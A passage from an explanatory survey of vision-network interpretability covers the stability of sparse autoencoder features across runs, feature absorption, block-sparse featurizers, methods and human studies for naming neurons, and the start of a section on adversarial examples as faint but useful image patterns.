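Larger dictionaries overlapped less from run to run. They should have overlapped more if the runs differed only because the network contains more features than one SAE has room for. Longer training increased the overlap, so some of the variation may come from stopping too early. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

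Vision SAEs have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* reports four runs on DINOv2 that differed only in the seed. When features were optimally matched between runs, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5. The paper suggests, as a first approximation, that half the features recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner 60 degrees away, so the average isn't comparable with the 42 and 30 percent for language models.

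### Does a matching feature do the same thing?

Two features can have the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li trained five SAEs on each of several layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, took 128 features from each SAE, and found their partners in the other four. Removing a feature means subtracting its contribution from every patch vector and letting the later layers run on what is left. If δ is the resulting change in the network's output, and δ′ is the change from removing the partner instead, the error is

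ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 photographs that neither SAE had trained on. Li counted the two removals as equivalent if ε was at most 0.25. A partner whose removal changes the output in the same direction but by only half as much would just pass.

| Layer | Directions in the SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with equivalent removals | Features with equivalents in all four other SAEs |
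|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Chance does not explain these successes. When Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Shuffling the partners among the trained features also produced no passes. But a close match in direction did not guarantee a pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closely matched pairs failed.

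A formula for the same error at the edited layer, before the later layers run, explains how this can happen:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how well the two features' activations agree from patch to patch, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features for fur have nearly the same direction (c = 0.95) and the same strength (r = 1), but one is more active on ears and the other on backs, so ρ is only 0.7. The error is then 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, which is far too large. If ρ were 0.95, the error would be about 0.2.

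Dictionary size also matters. In a preliminary run on layer 11 of DINOv2, removals were equivalent for 41 percent of pairs in SAEs with 6,144 directions, compared with 70 percent in SAEs half that size. Li's SAEs trained on only 4,000 photographs, and in layer 6 they used an average of 552 features per patch, compared with eight for the 32,000-direction DINOv2 dictionary. The low figure for layer 6 may therefore be due more to those SAEs than to the layer.

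*Archetypal SAE*'s remedy is to make every direction an average of real activations, as in the 32,000-direction dictionary. The paper reports that this makes a dictionary about as repeatable as those from older dictionary-learning methods, while reconstructing activations as well as an ordinary SAE. But repeatability alone doesn't show that the directions are part of the network. Two runs with the same seed agree perfectly, and two runs that build their directions from the same cluster centres have a lot in common before training starts. Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traces the method's stability to how the directions are initialized and how agreement is measured.

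### The dog feature that ignores Labradors

Some odd features are a predictable result of rewarding sparsity. Suppose a network represents any dog by the vector (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a Labrador. A poodle is then (1, 0) and a Labrador is (1, 1). A person would probably choose the directions "dog" and "Labrador", but an SAE can do better by its own measure:

| Dictionary | Activations for the poodle | Activations for the Labrador | Sparsity penalty for the Labrador |
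|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both dogs perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its first feature looks like a dog detector that fails on Labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the Labrador feature has absorbed part of the dog feature's role. With more directions available, the SAE may replace the general feature with separate ones for Labradors, poodles and beagles, which is called feature splitting. The network in this example represents "dog" equally strongly in every dog, so the dog feature's failure on Labradors comes entirely from the SAE.

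Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a general version. With the usual penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when some other feature is, unless the two have the same direction. It therefore can't have both a "dog" feature that is active for all dogs and a "Labrador" feature that is active only for Labradors. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features from an SAE trained on GPT-2, a language model, and found no exceptions on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. The proof also implies that splitting has no natural end, since with enough directions an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own direction.

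Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse features, and prove that larger dictionaries should then keep the common features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 directions. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew but returned when it grew further.

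That last result seems to contradict Dorrell's because the two theories constrain the SAE differently. Dorrell's SAE is penalized for its total activation, so using "dog" as well as "Labrador" always adds to the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, so an SAE below that limit can use both without penalty. Neither study tested a vision network, but both suggest that whether a dictionary contains a general dog feature depends partly on settings the researcher chose.

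Simple splitting explains few of the cases in which a feature has no equivalent in a second SAE. If one SAE has "dog" and the other has a feature for each breed, removing all the breed features together should have the same effect as removing "dog". Li tested this by replacing the partner feature with a weighted combination of the second SAE's features. The number of successes rose only from 304 to 345 of 2,560 pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most repeatable setting.

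### Dictionaries for noise and for untrained networks

An SAE will produce a dictionary even for random numbers. Li trained SAEs on noise with the same correlations between neurons as the real activations. For SigLIP, the SAEs left 10.6 percent of the variance unexplained in the noise and 9.6 percent in the real activations, but they needed 819 active features per vector for the noise and only 223 for the real activations. In layer 11 of DINOv2, the smaller SAEs needed 376 for noise and 76 for real activations. Good reconstruction by itself is therefore weak evidence that the directions are parts of the network. The smaller number of active features suggests that the real activations have some structure that SAEs can use, but that structure may not consist of separate directions.

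Another control replaces the trained SAE with one whose weights are still random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the two kinds of SAE on four layers of CLIP, using images that activate rarely used features to different degrees. In layers 3 and 9, the images for some trained features shared a clearer theme than those for random features, but many trained features in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the paper concludes that the difference is "not always sharp". It judged selected features by eye, so its results don't show what share of a trained dictionary's features are clearer than random ones.

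The most direct control is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and automated scores for how easy the features were to interpret were similar to those for trained models. This can happen because a random layer still turns similar inputs into similar activations. In a vision network with random filters, a striped shirt and a clear sky would still produce different activations, so an SAE might well find a "stripes" direction that reflects patterns in the photographs rather than anything the network learned.

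### Features that several networks share

Well before SAEs, researchers asked whether different networks learn the same features. In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random weights and matched neurons across them by how closely their activations rose and fell together. Some neurons had a single counterpart in the other network, while others corresponded only as groups. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues looked for matches between very different networks, including classifiers and image generators. They called the neurons that responded to the same parts of the same images "Rosetta neurons".

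*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues, extends the search from neurons to directions. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one sparse code. At each training step, the program encodes one network's activations for an image, then tries to reconstruct every network's activations from that code. This favours features useful to all the networks. The features Thasarathan and colleagues found range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects.

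Such a dictionary is better for finding candidates than for proving that networks agree because, as Li points out, the shared code lines up the networks' concepts by construction. Suppose one network detects snow and another detects skis. If the two nearly always appear together in the training photographs, a single shared feature could serve both networks, even though they detect different things. Photographs of snow without skis would reveal the mistake.

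A feature found in two separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one network's starting weights. It could still reflect a quirk of the training photographs, especially if both networks learned from ImageNet, though the mouse neurons are evidence against that explanation for high-low frequency detectors. Finding the feature in both networks also doesn't show that either one uses it. A real feature may exist in only one network, so the absence of DINOv2's sloping-ground features from a network trained on captions is not a good reason to dismiss them.

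### One curve cut into many directions

All these tests assume that a feature is a direction, but some features may have a shape. The angle of a curve is a continuous quantity that returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a network might represent it as a position on a loop. An SAE can only cover the loop with separate directions. For a circle in two dimensions, the number it needs depends on how much error is acceptable:

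| Evenly spaced directions | Largest angle to the nearest one | Largest share of the squared length missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.5° | 15% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 4% |
| 32 | 5.6° | 1% |

A larger dictionary would therefore report more features, although nothing in the network had changed. (This doesn't explain why the average cosine between runs is only about 0.5. Two sets of eight directions around a circle would still match at 0.92 or better, however one was turned relative to the other.)

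Fel and colleagues developed an alternative in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their block-sparse featurizers group the directions into blocks of, say, three. Each block g has a short list of numbers z_g, which may be negative, and the featurizer reconstructs an activation as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

where D_g holds the directions of the block. In two of their three designs, only the few blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ stay active. The length ‖z_g‖ gives the strength of the feature, as an SAE's activation does, and the individual numbers give its position within the block, such as the angle of the curve.

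The researchers went back to InceptionV1, where neurons and SAE features had each covered only a narrow range of angles. A single block was active for curves at every angle. They gave it 16 dimensions and examined how its output changed as they rotated a drawn curve. A component that repeated once per full turn accounted for 59 percent of the variance, one that repeated twice for 18 percent, and one that repeated three times for 12 percent. Each component traces a loop in its own plane, so the feature occupies about six dimensions, more than a simple circle needs. The component that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for the same curve upside down, which helps explain why some neurons respond equally to both.

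In DINOv3, most of the structure in a block was simpler. The average number of dimensions effectively used levelled off at about three, within a range of two to four, even when the researchers allowed 16.

They also built artificial data by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block-sparse methods recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary SAE. Because the researchers built the data from the kind of parts that blocks assume, the result shows that SAEs break up such shapes but doesn't show that real networks contain them.

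On real activations, they compared how many bits each method needs to describe a vector to a given accuracy. Blocks save some of these bits when identifying which parts are active. Picking one block from 100 takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, whereas picking any three directions from 300 takes 22.1. Blocks also leave less unexplained but need more numbers, and the comparison counts all of this. For DINOv3, blocks gave the shorter description at every dictionary size tested, and the best blocks had two to four dimensions.

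The most persuasive example is lighting, because the correct answer was known. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models while moving an artificial sun around them. One block in DINOv3 tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked how much shadow it cast, whichever object was in the picture. The researchers found these blocks by searching all of them for ones that varied with the lighting, so some agreement was inevitable. But a block that merely recognized one of the objects would not have tracked the lighting across all twelve.

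DINOv2's 32,000 directions therefore don't correspond to 32,000 separate concepts. Dividing by three wouldn't correct the count, because the number of slices varies with the shape and the dictionary. Many unnamed directions may be single values on a familiar scale. English has no word for a curve at 50 degrees or for a particular level of sunlight, because people name the scale and give a number. It is unknown whether this explains most unnamed directions.

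### Regions between landmarks

In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues suggest instead that each patch vector is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few reference points called archetypes. One mixture might place the patch near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around an archetype. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical term for adding sets of points.

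They expect such mixtures because of how attention works. An attention head sums vectors using positive weights that add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average, and the outputs of different heads are then added. This makes the hypothesis natural, but the vectors a head averages depend on the current image, and the formula doesn't make them cluster around a few fixed archetypes.

As evidence, the researchers report that the SAE's directions overlap more than an ideal set of independent directions would, and that the patch vectors of one image form a smooth, connected cloud with few dimensions, even with position information removed. The cloud is as consistent with curved shapes as with regions. The overlaps could partly come from the SAE. Working mainly with a language model, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that changing the design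 of an SAE's encoder changes how much its simultaneously active directions overlap.

### What removing or adding a direction shows

A direction could be stable, shared by several networks and easy to describe, yet have no effect on what those networks do. Researchers have to change the direction to find out whether it affects a network's behaviour. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation of a vision model should be understandable to people, testable by experiment and precise enough to let them alter the model's behaviour.

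If removing a direction changes the output, the later layers depend on that part of the activation, but the direction may still not be a natural unit of the network. Suppose a network has separate directions for dogs and cars, and a faulty SAE returns one halfway between them. Removing it would lower the scores for both dogs and cars, and a researcher who tested only photographs of dogs might wrongly conclude that it represents dogs alone. If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the network may still use the feature, because other directions can carry the same information.

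Causal scores therefore need a baseline. In a test on the language model Gemma 2, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average causal editing score of 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.56 for SAEs with fixed random decoder directions. Training the directions helped, but much of the score didn't depend on it. Li's test is stricter because two separately trained features must have the same effect to pass, and no random direction passed.

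Adding a direction tests whether that direction is enough to produce an effect. Fel and colleagues did something similar with whole blocks in SDXL, a text-to-image network. They prompted it for a pretzel, fixed the pretzel block at different values during the first steps of generation, and got different kinds of pretzel. They used only values near those the network had produced, because pushing an activation too far along a straight line can degrade the image.

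The same kind of experiment could help decide whether concepts are directions or regions. If "rabbit" is a direction in DINOv2, doubling its activation should give a stronger version of the same concept. If "rabbit" is a region, the same change should soon push the vector outside the range that a mixture of archetypes can produce, and the later layers might respond unpredictably.

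## How many learned features can be named?

A feature's name is useful only if it lets someone predict when the feature will be active. "Dog ear" is a good name for a feature that is active only on dogs' ears, but not for one that is active on spaniels' ears and velvet curtains. Researchers need a way to score names before they can count the features that have them, and the count depends heavily on the scoring method they choose.

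### A list of 1,197 concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced an early way to name neurons automatically. They merged several collections of annotated images into one, called Broden, which has about 63,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours, and most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

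To name a neuron, the program runs the images through the network and marks the positions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5 percent. It then compares the marked area M with the annotated area L for each concept:

overlap = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The overlap is the number of positions in both areas divided by the number in at least one. The neuron is assigned the concept with the largest overlap, provided that overlap is above 0.04. This threshold is low, and even the examples that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website are far from complete matches. Those neurons, for houses, dogs, trains and the like, have overlaps between about 0.09 and 0.29. In one AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, 81 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer qualified as object detectors, covering 40 kinds of object.

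The researchers also asked people to judge the labels. Three raters first wrote a short phrase each for every neuron after looking at the image patches that activated it most (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*). Other raters then decided whether each phrase was valid, and neurons with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. For these neurons, raters judged both the human phrase and the program's label without knowing which was which.

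| AlexNet layer | Interpretable neurons | Human phrases accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The program did worst on the first layer, although engineers have understood its stripes and colour blobs for decades. Bau and colleagues attributed this to the list, which had too few suitable colours and textures. In some other cases, the program and people disagreed about what the images had in common. The program called one neuron "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". Either name may fit the images that activate the neuron most strongly, but testing the first neuron on a striped shirt would show whether it responds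 to horizontal lines in general or only to crosswalks.

The count also depends on which directions the researchers try to name. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching direction fell by 80 percent, even though a compensating change to the next layer can exactly undo the replacement and leave the network's output unchanged.

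### How a bad label can pass

Suppose the images contain 20,000 patches, of which 400 show dog ears. The top 0.5 percent is then 100 active patches for each neuron. If 80 of a neuron's 100 active patches show dog ears, the label "dog ear" has a precision of 80 percent (the share of active patches that show ears) and a recall of 20 percent (the share of ear patches that are active). The active patches and ear patches together cover 100 + 400 − 80 = 420 patches, so the overlap is 80/420 = 0.19.

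The table compares this neuron with three others.

| The neuron's 100 patches | Label tested | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dog ears, 20 other things | dog ear | 80% | 20% | 0.19 | yes |
| 20 dog ears, 80 fringed shawls | dog ear | 20% | 5% | 0.04 (20/480) | just |
| 100 spaniel ears | dog ear | 100% | 25% | 0.25 | yes |
| 100 people, in images with 5,000 patches of people | person | 100% | 2% | 0.02 | no |

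The second neuron mainly responds to fringes, but the program may still call it a dog-ear detector if "fringe" and "shawl" are missing from the list. The third has the highest score, but its label wrongly implies that it responds to poodles. The fourth fails even though all 100 patches fit the label, because people fill so much of the images that 100 patches can never cover 4 percent of the area they occupy. All four scores also ignore weaker activations, which can have a different theme from the strong ones, as in CLIP's "Africa" neuron.

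### Labels written by other models

Later methods do not need pixel annotations. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2022, needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. To name a neuron, the program picks the word whose scores most closely track the neuron's activations across the images. The list can hold many thousands of words because nobody has to mark them in any image.

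MILAN, published the same year by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, has no fixed list of labels. It is a captioning system trained on descriptions that people wrote for neurons. Given the highlighted regions E of a neuron's strongest images, it looks for the description d that maximizes

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term raises the score of a description that is likely given these regions, and the second lowers the score of one that would be likely for any regions. Without the second term, "animals" might score higher than "animals with wet fur" only because people write it more often.

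MAIA, introduced by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, can also test its descriptions of neurons. It gives a vision-language model tools for finding the images that activate a neuron and for generating and editing images. If the images that activate the neuron most strongly all show men in bow ties, the model can generate pictures of a cat in a bow tie and a man in a suit without one, measure the neuron's activation on each, and revise the description.

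Newer methods mostly name SAE features. In 2024 Sukrut Rao and colleagues named features of CLIP by finding the word whose text vector is closest to the feature's direction. PRISM, from 2025, can give a feature several descriptions, and SAEExplainer, from 2026, uses activations to train the model that writes the descriptions.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) criticizes methods that rely on CLIP for depending on predefined vocabularies and missing subtle concepts that CLIP does not represent. Free-form descriptions do not need a predefined vocabulary, but a model trained on human descriptions will tend to propose what people usually mention. Its descriptions also need to be tested on new images, because in Gu and colleagues' test a language model often guessed wrong even after seeing examples of a feature's activity.

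### Starting from the annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, took an annotated concept and asked which features matched it. They used photographs of birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 directions on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, and recorded only whether each feature was active for an image. For each attribute, they looked for the feature with the highest

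F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first dog-ear neuron above would score 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.32.

Because an SAE may split a concept, they also matched attributes with small groups of features. The program adds one feature at a time, choosing each to cover images the group doesn't yet cover, and counts the attribute as present if any feature in the group is active. This works for a concept divided into cases, such as spaniel ears and poodle ears. It works less well for their own example, "striped belly", because a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies would both have to be active to indicate one, and the rule would also count a striped wing.

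Groups of features consistently matched attributes better than single features did. When the program could use up to 20 features, about half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. An SAE with random weights also matched some attributes, and matched more as its size increased, so the researchers subtracted its score from the trained SAE's. In one setting on COCO, the difference was 0.34 for a dictionary of 256 directions and 0.40 for one of 2,048. Every kind of SAE scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels, so the activations contain information about these attributes that the dictionaries don't isolate in a few features.

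A good match can still be misleading. The feature that best matched "sports ball" had four strongest images that were all about tennis, but one of them had no visible ball. To find such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, for example by giving a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one or removing an umbrella from a street. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score for a set of pairs is

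score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the share of pairs in which the features for the new attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Δ_rem is the same difference for the attribute it replaced. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 percent of pairs and off in 5 percent, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "plain" features switch on in 10 percent and off in 40 percent, Δ_rem is −0.30, and the score is 0.85 out of a possible 2.

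Untrained SAEs scored close to zero and trained ones clearly higher, so some of the matches do reflect a response to the attribute. But the match could make larger dictionaries look better than they were. For a common type of SAE trained on CLIP's bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 directions, while the score on edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The edits also switched groups matched to unedited attributes on or off in about 12 percent of cases for scenes and 21 percent for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, though one case in five seems high for features that are supposed to represent a single attribute.

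Sometimes the annotations were at fault. Annotators had missed the stripes in some images that activated the features for a striped breast. In another case, the features matched to "orange upperparts" were active for birds with orange undersides, so "orange" would have been a better name.

This method measures what share of the listed attributes appear in the dictionary, so it can't establish what share of the dictionary's features can be named. With three features per attribute, 312 attributes can account for at most 936 of the 4,096 features. The other 3,160, or 77 percent, would have no match even if every one were clear. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of these represent low-level or background properties.

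### Known concepts without labels

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to know whether SAEs could help biologists find visual traits that nobody has described, and they began with known concepts. They trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on DINOv3's patch vectors for ImageNet photographs, without using labels. They then used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined 151 classes, such as beds and roads. For each class, they picked the single feature that best predicted which patches belonged to it.

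They scored the match by average precision, which ranks all patches by the feature's prediction and averages the precision at each correct patch. A class with only three patches, ranked 3, 7 and 10, would score (1/3 + 2/7 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.31. A class counted as recovered if it scored 0.3 or more, so this one would just qualify.

| Method | Classes recovered |
|---|---|
| k-means | 2.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 7.9% |
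| Ordinary SAE | 26.4% |
| SAE with nested dictionaries | 40.5% |
| The same, with a fixed limit on active features | 57.6% |

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. Nested dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations from their first few directions alone as well as from all of them, which makes the SAE less likely to split general concepts. The best result corresponds to 87 of the 151 classes. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of SAE. On Perception Encoder, a network trained with captions, the same method recovered only 9.2 percent.

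The researchers then trained SAEs on about 56,000 pictures of fish and looked for ten body parts that experts had outlined in other pictures. They recovered seven. Parts that covered many patches, such as the head, tended to have better matches than rare ones.

Both tests used the annotations to choose the best feature, which would be impossible for a trait that nobody has annotated. The third test came closer to a real search. Some butterflies of the species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small differences in the wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they separated the two species in a look-alike pair:

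selectivity = 2 × | U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5 |

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of each species, and U is the number of pairs of images, one from each species, in which the feature is more active for the first species. Suppose a feature's activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three *erato* butterflies and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three *melpomene*. The *erato* value is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the selectivity is 2 × (0.89 − 0.5) = 0.78.

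For all three look-alike pairs tested, the top feature corresponded to a difference that biologists already used, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features for each pair did. One of the images that most activated a top feature had the wrong species label. Only one expert, who was also a co-author, judged the matches, so a stricter test would use several experts who didn't know which features had ranked highly.

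Beattie and colleagues say that they have validated a tool and have not discovered any new trait. The distinction matters because known concepts are easier to recover. People tend to have words for things that are common or conspicuous, and the fish results suggest that SAEs recover common things best. A trait that biologists have missed is more likely to be small or rare. To show that an SAE had found such a trait, researchers would have to measure it in butterflies that were not used in the search and rule out differences in lighting or in how collectors mounted the specimens.

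### Can people predict a neuron's response?

People can sometimes predict what will activate a feature they can't name, so some researchers have tested prediction instead. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people images that activated an InceptionV1 neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82 percent of the time with the help of feature visualizations and 92 percent with the help of photographs from the dataset. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues ran a similar test on 80 neurons or other units from each of nine networks, and found that none of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1.

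Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, above the 50 percent expected from guessing, because they could rule out an answer by noticing what the neuron did *not* respond to. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with a gain of about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32.

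Feature visualizations can also mislead. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks with a circuit that distinguishes optimized pictures from photographs. A neuron in these networks behaves normally on photographs, but its feature visualization shows whatever image the builders chose. Someone would have to build such a circuit deliberately, but the team also found that ordinary networks process optimized pictures differently from photographs through most of their layers. This is another reason to test neurons on photographs and drawn patterns as well, as Schubert and colleagues did.

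Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that leave no wrong answer to rule out. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and chose features that were important for classifying 559 images. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps for them. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the new image's heat map with values no higher than at the click, and m the share with values no higher than the map's average. The score is

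s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m) if p ≥ m, and s = 0.5 p/m otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click at p = 0.94 scores 0.9 and one at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. In the other task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study used a language model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. In all, the study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

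| Network | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features and found them easy to name, but they located them least accurately and disagreed most about the names. This is a reason to be cautious about any list of feature names that one team has compiled from strong examples.

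Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas scored best on both tasks. The correlation with the pointing score was 0.91, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from only six networks. Networks trained on labels may also have an advantage because they learned features for categories that people had already named.

The heat maps may hide some errors. They show which parts of the image make a feature active, as does the masking test that Fel and colleagues used on DINOv2's Elsewhere features. For an Elsewhere feature, the heat maps would highlight the rabbit. A participant could then click on the rabbit, write "rabbit" and do well on both tasks without learning that the feature is active on the grass.

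### Neurons against dictionary features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a blind comparison in which people rated neurons and SAE features from every layer of a vision transformer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE features higher in every layer. In a similar test on a vision-language model, *Line of Sight* (2025) found both kinds highly interpretable, with only a slight advantage for SAE features. Whether something looks interpretable is a loose test, so different groups of raters may well apply different standards.

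Features from the middle layers were the hardest to work out in the first of these studies. Some responded to the narrow space between two objects, and others to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. Raters needed time to identify these, but each can be described in a few words. Even an easy name can be incomplete. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside one of the square patches the network divides the image into. The name "L-shaped corner" fairly summarizes the feature's strongest examples, but would lead a reader to expect a response to many corners that don't produce one.

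### Unnamed so far, or impossible to name?

A program that labels neurons from a fixed list of concepts can't name a feature outside that list. Bau and colleagues warned that a neuron would score badly if it matched an understandable concept that Broden lacked. A high-low frequency detector would be one such neuron. Broden has 47 textures but no entry for a change from fine to coarse, and its makers removed words like "left" and "top" from its labels, so the labels couldn't show which side was which. The program would give the detector either no label or a wrong one, and neither result would show that it was a new kind of feature.

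Some of the features without a match respond to familiar things that the list left out. Others respond to several unrelated things, or appear in only one training run, and may not be worth naming. The rest might respond to coherent properties that nobody has recognized yet.

Features that people haven't yet managed to name can still be named later. An SAE split the InceptionV1 neuron that Olah's team couldn't categorize into familiar parts, and the Elsewhere features now have a name.

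It is much harder to show that a feature *cannot* be named. Anyone can invent a word for a feature, so the claim has to be that no short description would let people predict its activity. Failing to find such a description doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers could train people on examples, telling them after each guess whether they were right. If people learned to predict the feature's activity on new images, that would show they could recognize the feature even if they couldn't describe it. If they kept guessing at chance, the feature might be an arbitrary mixture or depend on information that people don't see.

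Existing counts suggest that about 6 to 51 percent of neurons have no name, if a name is any phrase that fits the examples activating the neuron most strongly.

| Neurons | Without a name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, next-to-last layer, sample of 50 | 6%, or 24% if neurons with several themes count as unnamed | researchers looked for a common theme |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 24% | raters accepted a written phrase |
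| AlexNet, all five layers | 36% | the same |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | 51% | the same |

A stricter test would raise these figures. If a name had to come from Broden and also satisfy the raters, the unnamed share in AlexNet would be about 46 percent in layer 5 and 78 percent in layer 1, assuming the program had no good labels for neurons that people couldn't describe. Requiring names to fit weak activations too would probably raise the unnamed share further. More time, better tools or a switch from neurons to SAE features could lower it. Relying on a list alone makes little sense for large dictionaries, because the 87 classes recovered from ADE20K can provide names for at most 87 of 16,384 features, leaving more than 99 percent unnamed. None of these figures is an estimate of how many features are impossible to name.

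## Do networks use visual information that people do not see?

Networks use visual information that people don't notice, though only part of it seems to be strictly invisible. The most direct evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network misclassifies them. After Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, many researchers treated them as malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make these mistakes because they rely on faint patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs.

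### A pattern too faint to notice

A faint pattern can be reliable because a network can add up evidence from thousands of pixels. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255. In pictures of cats, half of these values, scattered across the image, average 0.5 levels brighter than usual, and the other half average 0.5 levels darker. In pictures of dogs, the pattern is reversed. Each value also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10, so a single value is almost useless for telling cats from dogs.

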